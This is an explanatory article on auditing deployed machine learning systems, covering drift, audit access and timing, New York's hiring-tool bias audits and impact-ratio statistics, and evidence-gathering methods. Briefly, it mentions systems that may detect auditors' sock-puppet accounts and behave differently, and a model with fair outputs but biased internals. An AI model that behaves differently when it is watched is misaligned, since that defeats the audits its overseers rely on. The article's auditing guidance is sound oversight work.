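# Auditing deployed machine learning systems and choosing the audit method

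## What an audit of a deployed model is and why its result ages

An audit of a deployed machine learning system is a systematic check on a model that already makes or informs real decisions. A machine learning model is a program that derives its rules from past data. Banks use such models to grant loans, employers to screen job applicants, and online platforms to rank what people see. The auditor compares the system with a stated claim, standard or expectation, so that someone can be held accountable for the result. The name comes from accounting, but much of the method comes from social science. In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa links AI audits to studies that social scientists began in the 1960s to test whether employers and lenders obeyed the new civil rights laws.

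The result of an audit of a deployed model can become outdated because the model stays in use after the audit. It is applied to new people and is often updated, so a finding that was correct in January can be wrong by June. Financial audits differ because the accounts for a finished year don't change after the auditor signs them.

### The terms, on one example

A lender receives 10,000 loan applications a month (all figures for this lender are invented). Its model estimates each applicant's probability of default within a year, and its software approves anyone below 8%, which is about 6,000 people a month. The *deployed model* consists of the trained model, the 8% threshold and the software around them. If the lender lowers the threshold to 6%, fewer people get loans, so for an auditor the deployed model has changed even though the trained model is the same.

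*Pre-release evaluation* happens before the lender uses the model on applicants. The lender's modellers run the model on, say, 50,000 old loans whose outcomes they already know, and compare predicted with actual defaults. *Monitoring* begins when the model goes into use. Each month the lender's staff tabulate the approval rate, the average score, the share of applications with missing fields, and defaults as they come in. An *audit* starts from a claim. Suppose the lender has told its regulator that predicted and actual default rates differ by at most one percentage point in every region. An auditor works out what evidence would refute that claim, collects it, and reports a finding the regulator can act on. The monthly tables may well be part of the evidence.

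American bank supervisors make similar distinctions in different terms. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three agencies issued jointly in April 2026, a bank generally validates a model before first use, then monitors it and compares its outputs with actual outcomes. Internal audit then assesses whether that work is rigorous, generally without repeating it. The guidance, which replaced a 2011 text, is not enforceable and excludes generative and agentic AI, according to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). It therefore covers a lender's conventional scoring model but not a language model that summarises applicants' bank statements.

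The word "audit" has no settled meaning. The Marquand House Collective, the group of researchers (including Metaxa) who wrote the 2026 book *Auditing AI*, defines it as a "rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations ..." that pertain to an AI system (quoted in Diakopoulos, *Auditing AI Behavior*, 2026). This definition does not require independence, but *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines an audit as a "systematic, independent, and evidence-based evaluation". Sources conflict more sharply over access. Metaxa describes AI audits as a way to understand a system without direct access to its internals, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which is about the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, includes deep access to non-public information in its definition.

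It seems best to define an audit broadly and to expect auditors to state how independent they were and what access they had. Narrower definitions could exclude a bank's internal audit or a journalist's investigation, whatever it found. Brundage and colleagues usefully distinguish evaluation, which measures a property, from verification, which confirms whether a particular claim is true. An audit may need both. For example, an auditor might compute the gap between predicted and actual defaults (evaluation) and then check the claim that the gap stays under one point (verification).

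### How a sound result goes stale

Suppose the auditor confirms the lender's claim in January. People in the field use *drift* to mean most of what can go wrong after that. The term covers changes in the inputs, in the relation between inputs and outcomes, and in the served model itself, and these call for different responses.

An audit result can become outdated when the mix of applicants changes. Suppose the model misjudges 5% of people with long credit histories and 15% of people with short ones. If 90% of applicants have long histories, the overall error rate is 6%. An advertising campaign then brings in younger applicants, and the share with long histories falls to 60%. The overall error rate rises to 9%, even though the model is no worse on either group. An audit that reported only the overall rate is now inaccurate, but the separate rates for the two groups would still hold.

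Something similar happened to American borrowers during the pandemic. Income support and payment holidays raised many people's credit scores, and the share of borrowers with subprime scores (below 620) fell from about 23% to 18%, according to Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues (2024) in *The Effects of Credit Score Migration on Subprime Auto Loan and Credit Card Delinquencies*. Among subprime borrowers, the delinquent share of car-loan balances rose from 12% at the end of 2019 to 15% in late 2023. When these Federal Reserve economists held every borrower's score at its 2019 level, the late-2023 figure was 10.4% instead of 15.2%. Much of the apparent deterioration therefore came from a change in which borrowers were left in the subprime band. A given score had also come to represent somewhat different people, so this is not a pure case of changing inputs.

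The relation between features and default can change too, and then even group-by-group figures fail. After 2000, American subprime lenders sold a growing share of their mortgages to investors (securitization). The investors saw documented facts such as credit scores. Lenders who would not bear the losses had less reason to check anything else, such as whether an applicant's job was secure, so borrowers with any given score became riskier. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, fitted a default model to loans from 1997–2000 and applied it to later ones. It predicted too few defaults, and the shortfall widened as securitization rose. The errors were largest for borrowers with low scores and large loans relative to the house's value.

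A model fitted and tested entirely within the earlier period had an average error of about zero, which suggests that the modelling method was not at fault. Refitting the model on a rolling window of recent loans and allowing for house prices still left about half of the error, so regular refitting helps but did not fully correct for this kind of change.

A third possibility is that the lender or its supplier updates the model. Rajan and colleagues record that in November 2007 the rating agency Standard & Poor's adjusted its mortgage default model, raising predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60%. If the invented lender bought its predictions from such a supplier, the same adjustment would raise an applicant's predicted default risk from 6% to 9.6%, above the 8% threshold, even though nothing about the applicant had changed. Firms that rent a language model face the same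 risk, since the provider can change the model.

Finally, the model's own decisions alter the data. Suppose 500 self-employed people apply each month, the model overstates their risk, and the lender approves only the 50 with the strongest figures. A year later, the lender has repayment records for the approved applicants but none for the rejected ones. Even if the approved applicants repay well, that does not show how the others would have done. If the lender retrains on its own loan book, the new model learns from borrowers the old one selected, and the original mistake can persist without showing up in the records.

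An audit result therefore has a *temporal validity*, the period over which it remains a true description of the system in use. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion may mislead in some respects "within days or weeks". Their warning concerns frontier developers, who change their systems constantly. A result for a scoring model that nobody changes, used in a steady market, may well hold for much longer. In both cases, their remedy is to state each finding with the assumptions it rests on and let it lapse automatically when one of them fails. An event that requires a fresh audit, such as a new model version, is a *re-audit trigger*. They concede that there is no consensus on how large a change must be to count as one.

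### Who audits, with what access, and when

The lender's product team knows the model best and can check it at any time, but it also has a stake in the result. Diakopoulos prefers to call the team's work "evaluation" or "assurance" rather than an audit. An internal audit or risk unit is further removed from the model, and the value of its findings depends largely on how much power and independence it has within the firm.

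In what Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call an external audit, the auditee hires an outsider under a contract that sets the scope. New York City's Local Law 144 requires such an audit for automated hiring tools. The weak point is payment, because even where the fee does not depend on the result, the auditor may suspect that the next engagement does, a concern that Brundage and colleagues raise. Cen and Alur reserve the term "third-party auditor" for people the auditee has not hired, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits. Other writers also use it for hired firms, so it helps to check who is paying the auditor.

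Outsiders can audit a system without anyone's permission. American Airlines' competitors noticed their flights missing from the results in SABRE, American's booking system for travel agents, and compiled data on the pattern. The US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983 and eventually banned such "display bias". A recent audit, which Metaxa described to Penn Engineering, tested chatbots on abortion law in the 50 states. Their accuracy averaged around 78% but ranged from 44% in North Dakota to 99% in Vermont.

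The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) ranks assessments from low to high independence. Its researcher Miranda Bogen points out in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* that the most independent parties often lack the technical access to verify what they are told. They also tend to arrive after release, when fixing a design costs more.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual names for levels of access. With *black-box* access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs, which at the lender means submitting made-up applications and noting the scores. *White-box* access lets the auditor inspect the model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers set by training), and retrain it experimentally. Partial access to the internals is called *grey-box* access. *Outside-the-box* access covers the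 surrounding material: training data, documentation, logs, internal tests and staff. An auditor may have outside-the-box access without being able to query the model. How much access an audit needs is disputed, and if the lender rents its model, it may be unable to grant white-box access.

Cen and Alur divide audits by timing into prospective and retrospective. A prospective audit takes place before release or after a major modification, or it tests behaviour under conditions that have not yet arisen, such as how the lender's model would score applicants in a recession. A retrospective audit examines past behaviour and may be periodic, continuous, or prompted by an event such as a complaint. New York's law combines two of these types by requiring an audit before first use and another every year.

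If the lender replaces its model the day after a yearly audit, the new version will process 120,000 applications before the next audit. A quarterly cycle cuts that to 30,000, and re-auditing every new version cuts it to the number that arrive while the auditor works. Brundage and colleagues would set the frequency by what is being audited, with a deep review of governance once or twice a year, a review for each release or serious incident, and continuous automated checks on behaviour that can change overnight.

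### What NIST found about monitoring in 2026

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a March 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), examines how close practice is to being ready for this. It defines monitoring as any type of measurement once a system is at least partly in operation. Rao, Keller and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025, one for federal agencies, one for outside experts and a larger one for industry and research groups. They put total participation at over 250, although their figures for the separate workshops (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216. They also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and finding the rest through citations and attendees' suggestions. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements by theme.

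The result is six monitoring categories. The report mainly covers generative AI but describes its concepts as relevant to other models, and the right-hand column below applies them to the lender.

| Category | Question | What the lender might measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Gap between predicted and actual defaults |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Share of applications that time out |
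| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and of high quality? | How often loan officers override a score, and why |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Forged income data that raises scores |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and directives? | Evidence that lending law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether whole districts lose access to credit |

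Rao and colleagues conclude that best practices, validated methods and common terms are all still "nascent". The barriers they list under functionality include detecting drift and the shortage of *labels*, the true outcomes against which one scores predictions. The lender, for example, cannot tell whether a January loan defaulted within a year until the following January. Attendees asked how often to re-evaluate and whether "continuous really" means continuous. Researchers whom Rao and colleagues cite also ask what should trigger a re-evaluation. This evidence records what practitioners and authors said, so it cannot show how often monitoring fails in practice, but it is fairly good evidence that people who do this work have no agreed method.

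By the definitions above, monitoring is a routine that usually belongs to the operator, while an audit ends in a finding on a stated claim, and somebody must answer for that finding. Both can use the same data, and a continuous audit may run the same scripts as monitoring.

### The order of an auditor's decisions

Because so little is settled, the auditor has to make a series of choices, and the early ones limit the later ones. The auditor first has to turn a concern ("the model is unfair to the self-employed") into a claim that evidence could refute. That claim determines what access the auditor should ask for and which method of gathering evidence is suitable. The auditor then measures accuracy, using outcomes that are scarce, late or shaped by the model. An auditor who repeats the test needs a procedure that does not raise false alarms merely because of the repetition, and needs to know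 that the model under test is still the one in service. The auditor must also look for failures that nobody specified in advance and consider whether the owner or the model behaves differently for auditors. The auditor can state what the evidence supports, and for how long, only after these steps. The owner must then decide whether to keep, adjust, retrain or withdraw the model, and somebody has to check later whether the owner carried out that decision.

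## Turning a concern into a claim that can be tested

An auditor can test a question such as "is this system fair?" or "does it still work?" only once someone has turned it into a claim that a finding could contradict. The claim needs to specify five things: the system and its version, the population, the measure, the tolerance (how far the measure may stray before the claim fails) and the period. The lender's claim to its regulator about default rates specifies a population, a measure and a tolerance but no version or period, so the lender could defend it with figures from a model it has since replaced. A complete claim would be that, for loans that version 4 of the model approved at the 8% threshold between January and June 2025, predicted and actual default rates within a year differ by at most one percentage point in every region.

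Changing any one part of a claim can change whether it holds. Suppose an employer uses software to choose whom to interview (these figures are also invented). Over six months, the software selects 120 of 400 women, a selection rate of 0.30, and 200 of 500 men, a rate of 0.40. A group's *impact ratio* is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so the women's ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. If the employer has claimed a ratio of at least 0.80, the claim fails. Each later row of the table changes one part of the claim, which then holds.

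| Part changed | Change | Women | Men | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 120 of 400 | 200 of 500 | 0.75 |
| System and version | New version with a lower cut-off score | 220 of 400 | 320 of 500 | 0.86 |
| Population | Office posts only | 60 of 300 | 40 of 200 | 1.00 |
| Measure | Rejections instead of selections (men's rate over women's) | 280 of 400 | 300 of 500 | 0.86 |
| Tolerance | Minimum of 0.70 instead of 0.80 | 120 of 400 | 200 of 500 | 0.75 |
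| Period | Last three months only | 75 of 200 | 100 of 250 | 0.94 |

The choice of population matters because women do at least as well as men in each kind of post but worse overall. The software selects only a fifth of applicants of either sex for office posts, while for other posts it selects 60 of 100 women and 160 of 300 men. Women fall short overall because most of them applied for office posts. The separate figures are the right ones if the concern is that the software treats women worse than men who want the same job, and the pooled figure is right if the concern is how few women reach an interview at all. The period is probably the easiest part of the claim to abuse. An employer that reports only the last three months leaves out the first three, when the ratio was 0.56.

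Cen and Alur express such requirements as a function *g* of the model, which complies when *g* is zero or less. For a minimum impact ratio of 0.80, *g* is 0.80 minus the model's ratio. The ratio here is 0.75, so *g* is 0.05 and the software does not comply. The arithmetic is the same without this notation, but writing *g* down requires choosing a measure and a threshold.

### What New York's hiring law fixes and what it leaves open

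New York City's Local Law 144 can be used to check how many of the five parts a legal text supplies. The law, passed in 2021 as the New York City Council's *Int. No. 1894-A*, covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job candidates or employees up for promotion. They may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has done a "bias audit" of it within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

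The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) applies the law to a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A score that counts equally with a recruiter's reading of the CV therefore appears not to be covered. The auditor must compute selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined (Hispanic women, for example). The section on bias audits does not require an audit sooner than scheduled when the vendor updates the tool, so it leaves open which version the audit must cover.

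The population and the period are only partly fixed. The audit must use historical data, meaning data from real use of the tool. Test data, such as made-up applications, are allowed only when there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit. An employer may rely on data pooled from several employers if it contributed its own or has never used the tool. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, those employers need not have been hiring for the same type of position. As the office posts show, pooling across positions can create a gap that exists in none of them, and it can also hide one. The answers set no time range, but an audit that uses only some of the data should include the reason.

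Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, would require audits to use data from the last 12 months and from hiring relevant to New York. They sell audit software and collected published audits while building it. The population breakdowns in some of these audits led them to believe that the data came from outside the city, but this is only a suspicion because they do not say how many audits they mean.

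Local Law 144 sets no tolerance, so an audit can satisfy it whatever ratio the auditor finds. The 0.80 benchmark comes from the *four-fifths rule*, a federal rule of thumb under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino describe the law as relying on this rule, but the city's rules contain no such pass mark. They require the auditor to calculate the ratio and the employer to publish it. According to the department's answers, the law requires no specific action on the results, though other laws against discrimination still apply. One worked example in the Rules of the City of New York's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* shows ratios of 0.58 for white applicants and 0.33 for Asian women, with no comment on either.

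The federal documents behind the measure are also changing. The city takes its race and sex categories from the EEO-1, a workforce report to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The commission voted 2–1 in December 2026 to end that report, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). It also plans to rescind the guidelines that the city says its calculations are consistent with, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. An auditor would do better to write the categories and the benchmark into the claim itself than to cite a federal document that may be withdrawn.

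### How much a ratio of 0.75 can prove

Two audits can report the same ratio of selection rates from very different amounts of evidence. If the software selects *a* of *n* people in one group and *b* of *m* in the other, the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is approximately √(1/*a* − 1/*n* + 1/*b* − 1/*m*). For 120 of 400 and 200 of 500, the ratio is 0.75 and the standard error is 0.094. Taking 1.96 standard errors either side of ln 0.75 and converting back to ratios gives a 95% interval from 0.62 to 0.90.

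With a tenth of the applicants, if the tool selects 12 of 40 women and 20 of 50 men, the ratio is still 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75, but the standard error rises to 0.297 and the interval runs from 0.42 to 1.34. These data are weak evidence of any gap, because they fit both a tool that selects women at less than half the men's rate and one that selects women a third more often than men.

The larger sample shows a gap, since its whole interval lies below 1, but it does not show that the underlying ratio is below 0.80, because the interval includes 0.80. At the same selection rates, the employer would need about 7,300 applicants instead of 900 for the interval to exclude 0.80.

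The verdict on the 900 applicants therefore depends on whether the auditor must prove a violation or the employer must prove compliance. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor keeps a starting presumption unless the evidence is strong enough to reject it. The evidence here is too weak to reject either presumption, so the employer passes if the auditor presumes that the ratio is at least 0.80 and fails if the auditor presumes that it is below 0.80. Presuming compliance also gives the employer a reason to hand over as little data as possible, since a small sample can hardly ever prove a violation.

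Local Law 144 does not specify the presumption, which makes its phrase "statistically significant" hard to apply. A statistically significant result can justify rejecting a presumption but cannot confirm one. As Cen and Alur point out, an auditor who presumes compliance therefore cannot obtain a significant result confirming that a tool complies, however much data the employer supplies. The department has set no specific requirement for significance and leaves the judgment to the auditor.

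Small groups make the problem worse. In the city's other worked example, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, for a ratio of 0.789. One more selection would raise it to 0.90. The auditor may leave this group out of the ratios because it makes up less than 2% of the data. But the example with the 0.33 ratio has only 168 applicants, so its four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men are 2.4% of the data and must stay in. Three of the four score above the median, so the group ties for the highest rate, which is the denominator of every other group's ratio. A minimum number of people would be a better test for leaving a group out than a share of the data.

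Someone still has to choose the tolerance, and four-fifths is only a convention. In the invented example, eight more women would raise the ratio to 0.80, whereas equal rates would take forty more. A ratio also doesn't show the size of the gap. Rates of 3% and 4% have the same ratio, 0.75, as rates of 60% and 80%, but the gap is 1 applicant in 100 in the first case and 20 in the second. An employer could reasonably limit the gap as well.

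Where errors have a price, the price can guide the choice. For the lender, one percentage point on 6,000 approved loans means 60 unexpected defaults from each month's lending, and the lender can work out what those cost. Whatever the basis, the parties should fix the number before anyone sees the results. (Cen and Alur use "tolerance" for something else, the rate of false alarms an auditor will accept. That needs fixing in advance too.)

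### Tools that give a score

Many hiring tools produce a score instead of a yes or no. For these tools, the city's rules replace the selection rate with a *scoring rate*, the share of a group whose scores are above the median for all applicants. The impact ratio is a group's scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

This measure can miss a large gap. Suppose half of 100 women score 40 and half score 60, while half of 100 men score 40 and half score 80. The median of all 200 scores is 50, and half of each group scores above it, so the impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews everyone who scores over 70, it will interview 50 men and no women.

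Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, built several theoretical cases of this kind and then looked for the problem in real data. A recruitment company gave them scores from ten models, with the sex and ethnicity of 77,460 candidates. The company advanced candidates who scored at least 50 out of 100, so Filippi and colleagues could compare the impact ratio at that cut-off with the ratio at the median. In four of the 20 comparisons (ten models and two attributes), one ratio fell below 0.80 for some group and the other did not. In three of those four, the median-based ratio missed the gap. The two ratios agreed in most comparisons, but an auditor cannot tell from the median alone which cases are the exceptions.

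Filippi and colleagues propose computing the impact ratio at every possible cut-off. They then use two measures, the average of those ratios and the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.80. Both measures are 0.75 for women in the example above, so both would flag the tool at the paper's suggested threshold of 0.80. If the employer has a fixed cut-off, the simplest approach is to measure selection at that cut-off. The two measures are more useful when recruiters work down a ranked list and stop at a different place each time.

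### Applicants missing from the calculation

An impact ratio covers only applicants whose sex or race the employer knows. The city forbids auditors to infer these from other information, such as a name, and requires the summary to include the number of people in an "unknown" category. The city's first worked example has 250 people in that category and 2,571 whose categories are known.

A group that size can change the result. Suppose that, besides the 400 women and 500 men, another 100 applicants did not state their sex and the software selected 40 of them. If those 40 were all women and the 60 it rejected were all men, the selection rates would be almost equal, at 160 of 440 for women and 200 of 560 for men. If the 40 were all men and the 60 all women, the rates would be 120 of 460 for women and 240 of 540 for men, a ratio of 0.59. Neither extreme is likely, but an auditor who reports 0.75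 without this range assumes that people who leave the question blank are much like those who answer it.

Some employers collect no demographic data. Cen and Alur note that even a large set of historical records may then be useless for the required calculation, so the auditor may have to use test data instead. The department has set no requirements for how to make test data, and different methods could give very different results.

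Galdon Clavell and González Sendino also object to the 2% exclusion. They cite census figures in which men and women of two or more races each make up less than 2% of New Yorkers, as do the Native American and Pacific Islander groups. An audit whose data matched the city's population could omit all of these groups from its ratios. Their claim that the law "systematically excludes" these groups is too strong, because the auditor chooses whether to exclude them. The summary must still give the number of applicants and the selection rate for each excluded group, so readers can calculate the ratio.

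### Groups, individuals and the organisation around the tool

An impact ratio compares outcomes between groups, while a paired test checks whether one decision would have been different if the applicant had belonged to another group. In a paired test, the auditor submits the same application twice, changing only the applicant's sex, for example, and compares the scores. The two methods can give different results. If software gives higher scores for unbroken employment and fewer women than men have it, changing the sex on an application may not change the score even though the impact ratio is 0.75. If the software instead adds ten points for women who apply to one department and deducts ten for women who apply to another, the overall ratio could be 1.00 even though nearly every paired test finds a difference.

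*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) tries to connect the two. The method changes the features that reveal a protected trait to the advantaged group's values, leaves the qualifications alone, and scores the person again. On a census data set, where an income above $50,000 stood in for advancing to the next stage, reviewing the 5% of decisions that the method ranked highest caught 55% of the harmed candidates, compared with 6% when cases were selected by group membership.

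"Harmed" here means that the same re-scoring would turn a rejection into an acceptance, so there was no independent record of discrimination to check against. Neither of Barach's two data sets contains hiring decisions. Correcting the flagged decisions raised the impact ratio substantially, but not to the four-fifths level. Features that Barach had counted as merit were correlated with the protected traits, and a paired test that holds merit fixed does not remove the part of the gap that comes from those features.

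Neither test measures whether the scores predict job performance. One commenter in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected to the city's first draft for this reason, arguing that a bias audit has to consider the validity of the scores. If the concern is that the software rejects good candidates, the claim has to include a measure of job performance, which an impact ratio does not provide.

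The numbers also depend on decisions that people in the organisation made, such as what counts as "selected". *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) proposes a *criterion audit* to examine these decisions. An independent auditor checks a system against a public list of conditions derived from a law or standard. The evidence must clearly show whether each condition is met. The auditor first establishes what the system is and how the organisation uses it. The organisation then submits documents, which the auditor verifies, for instance by watching staff repeat a calculation. Finally, the auditor publishes a verdict on each condition and an overall verdict, and certifies the outcome.

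For Local Law 144, Lam and colleagues drew up three sets of conditions. The first, on disparate impact, covers the data, the definition of a positive outcome, the ratios and their statistical significance. The second, on governance, requires a named party that is responsible for bias risks, has enough influence to change the product, and has carried out its duties before the audit. The third requires the auditee to have identified and evaluated the risks of bias. The law itself requires only the disparate impact analysis.

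Lam and colleagues give an example of why the extra conditions matter. Suppose the risk assessment finds that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results. A selection rate that counts everyone above some score would then measure the wrong thing, and an auditor who saw only the table of selections might never find out.

In Lam and colleagues' version of this approach, which they apply to Local Law 144, the auditee runs the tests and the auditor checks them. They argue that this keeps auditors impartial, because auditors don't judge their own tests, but concede that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. Most of these researchers work for BABL AI, which has performed such audits. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who also worry about relying on the auditee's data, suggest that regulators fully re-examine a small random share of audited systems.

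An auditee can pass with low impact ratios, because the main conditions require it to disclose the ratios but set no minimum. The invented employer could pass with its 0.75, as long as it had calculated and disclosed the figure properly and put someone in charge of the risk.

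## Choosing the access and the method of gathering evidence

The kind of evidence that could refute a claim depends on what the claim is about. The lender's claim to its regulator is about defaults. Made-up applications cannot test it, because made-up applicants never repay or default. If the lender had claimed that its model does not use an applicant's neighbourhood, made-up applications would be the better test.

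The available data also limit the choice of method. Under an agreement with the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), a civil rights organisation, the online lender Upstart appointed the law firm Relman Colfax to test its lending for discrimination. The firm was to review the kinds and quality of data Upstart kept before choosing the tests.

### Paired queries and test sets

The paired test from the hiring example is a *correspondence experiment*. Researchers first used the method on people, by answering job advertisements with matched applications under different names. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, applied it to four small open language models, using 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with large minority populations. They submitted each application twice, once as recorded and once with the neighbourhood's minority share and relative income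 replaced by those of a nearby, mostly white neighbourhood with a similar income level. The applicant's own finances stayed the same. Three of the four models denied the original version significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where one model denied 54.7% of the original versions and 34.0% of the altered ones.

The auditor analyses only the pairs in which the decision changed. If the attribute made no difference, the changes should split about evenly between the two directions. Suppose that, in 1,000 pairs, the model denies only the minority version 60 times and only the white version 20 times. McNemar's test divides the difference, 40, by the square root of the total, 80, which gives about 4.5 standard errors, an imbalance that chance would hardly ever produce.

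Paired queries need few resources and only black-box access, and they give good evidence of cause because the two applications differ only in the attributes the auditor varies. Their main limitation is that the auditor learns only about those attributes and the outputs recorded. Mistral-7B, one of the four models, showed almost no gap in its decisions, so an audit that recorded only approvals and denials would have passed it. But when the model denied both versions of an application, it tended to give more reasons for the minority version, and applicants have to deal with those reasons before they reapply.

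Paired queries also don't show how many people a problem affects. Agarwal and colleagues used only applications that real lenders had denied, so the gap among ordinary applicants could be larger or smaller.

A *test set* is a collection of cases with known answers, and it suits claims about how often a system is right. The test of chatbots on abortion law used one. Running the cases takes little effort, but someone has to establish the correct answers and keep them up to date. Casper and colleagues warn that results depend heavily on how evaluators design the inputs. They also mention contamination, where the test cases were in the model's training data, so a high score may reflect memorization. Writing new cases avoids this, but someone then has to establish the answers to those too.

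### Decision logs and outcomes

A decision log records the inputs, score and decision for each real person the system assessed, and the outcome where the auditee has it. For *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), Coots, Bartlett and colleagues obtained records of 79,251 personal loans that an American online lender made in 2019, with every variable its model used. They reasoned that a lender that prices risk accurately should earn similar returns on loans to each group. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to women earned 9.1% and loans to men 8.3%.

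A lending model without race or sex among its inputs underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers and overestimated that of women. Because of these errors, women paid too much for their risk and Black borrowers too little. Paired queries that changed an applicant's race or sex could not have revealed these errors, because changing an attribute that is not an input cannot change the model's output.

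An auditor with access to logs still has to choose the right measure. Comparing default rates can suggest discrimination where there is none. Suppose a lender estimates every applicant's risk perfectly and approves everyone below 8%. If the approved applicants in one town all have a 2% risk and those in another all have a 7% risk, default rates will differ by five percentage points even though the lender applied the same rule to everyone. Economists call this *inframarginality*. Comparing returns largely avoids the problem, because the interest rate should already reflect the risk. The lender that Coots and colleagues studied did seek higher returns on riskier loans, but they found that this should have made loans to Black borrowers and men more profitable, not less.

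The lender withheld its own risk scores, so Coots and colleagues had to build a substitute model from the same variables. Their finding about the lender's model is therefore an inference, but a fairly strong one, because at any given interest rate Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men. They also had to rely on estimates of race and sex based largely on names. A test of returns covers only people who received loans, so a lender that turned away minority applicants at random and priced the rest fairly would pass.

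Log analysis also requires the auditee's cooperation, and a three-year loan can take three years to produce a full repayment record.

### Simulated accounts and donated data

Auditing a social media feed is harder than auditing a loan model because what a user sees depends on all of that user's past activity. One solution is the *sock puppet*, an account the auditor controls to imitate a user. According to *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023), auditors can run sock puppets without the platform's cooperation. But most platforms' terms forbid them, and some systems may detect them and behave differently.

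In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 such accounts on X for 24 days after the 2024 US election. A language model controlled each account, following one of 14 descriptions of a person's background and politics. Accounts with the same description followed the same instructions but could show X a different age, gender or location, so differences between their feeds could be attributed to X's response to that attribute. These attributes made little difference on average, but some had effects within single descriptions, in different directions. X's algorithmic feed contained more toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts than its chronological feed.

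Sock-puppet audits can mislead if the simulated behaviour does not resemble real behaviour. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier sock-puppet studies, with about nine person-months of work, and found that the situation had changed significantly in three years. Data obtained under European privacy law suggested that, in some tests, TikTok's algorithm may have ignored some of the accounts' explicit actions. If so, a finding that those actions had no effect on the feed might not be evidence of what happens when real people take them.

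Auditors can instead ask real users for their data. *AutoLike* (2025) describes a study in which 347 TikTok users donated records of how often they liked videos and how much of each one they watched. Diakopoulos argues that donated data have more *ecological validity* than simulated data, meaning they come from conditions closer to real use, and that this makes an audit harder for a company to dismiss.

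This argument is good for claims about what people see, but weaker for claims about what the algorithm causes. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) points out that real browsing histories cannot separate the algorithm's recommendations from the user's own choices. A donor whose feed is full of extreme videos may have searched for them. Recruitment is also expensive, and people who volunteer their data may differ from those who don't.

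Some designs combine controlled inputs with data from real users. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023) used a fixed list of searches and videos on real people's YouTube accounts, so the account histories were real but the searches and videos were the same for everyone. An auditor could also use a small set of donated data to check whether sock puppets like, skip and watch at realistic rates.

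### Code, training data, weights and people

Reading the code can reveal a questionable design choice before anyone measures its effects. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes when ranking posts. The company's own data scientists later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had seen the weights could have questioned them earlier, but could not have told from the code how large their effect was.

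Inspecting a model's variables one at a time can also miss discrimination. Relman Colfax (2024) found no quantitative evidence that any variable in Upstart's model was a close proxy for a protected group, but did find approval disparities for Black applicants. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2021) had already noted that this kind of analysis cannot rule out variables acting as a proxy in combination. The work is also slow. Upstart updated its model before Relman Colfax had finished analysing a less discriminatory alternative to the earlier version.

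White-box access also lets the auditor intervene inside the model. In *activation steering*, the auditor runs the model on two contrasting sets of inputs, computes the average difference in its internal activations, and adds that difference to the activations while the model processes other inputs. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) uses this method to measure how sensitive a model is to a concept such as gender.

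In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) compared this method with paired queries. They gave Google's Gemma 3 model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was associated with Black or White Americans, and found no bias in its decisions. But inside the model, the difference between the two versions grew from layer to layer. Adding it back at certain layers reversed nearly all decisions, though mainly in one direction.

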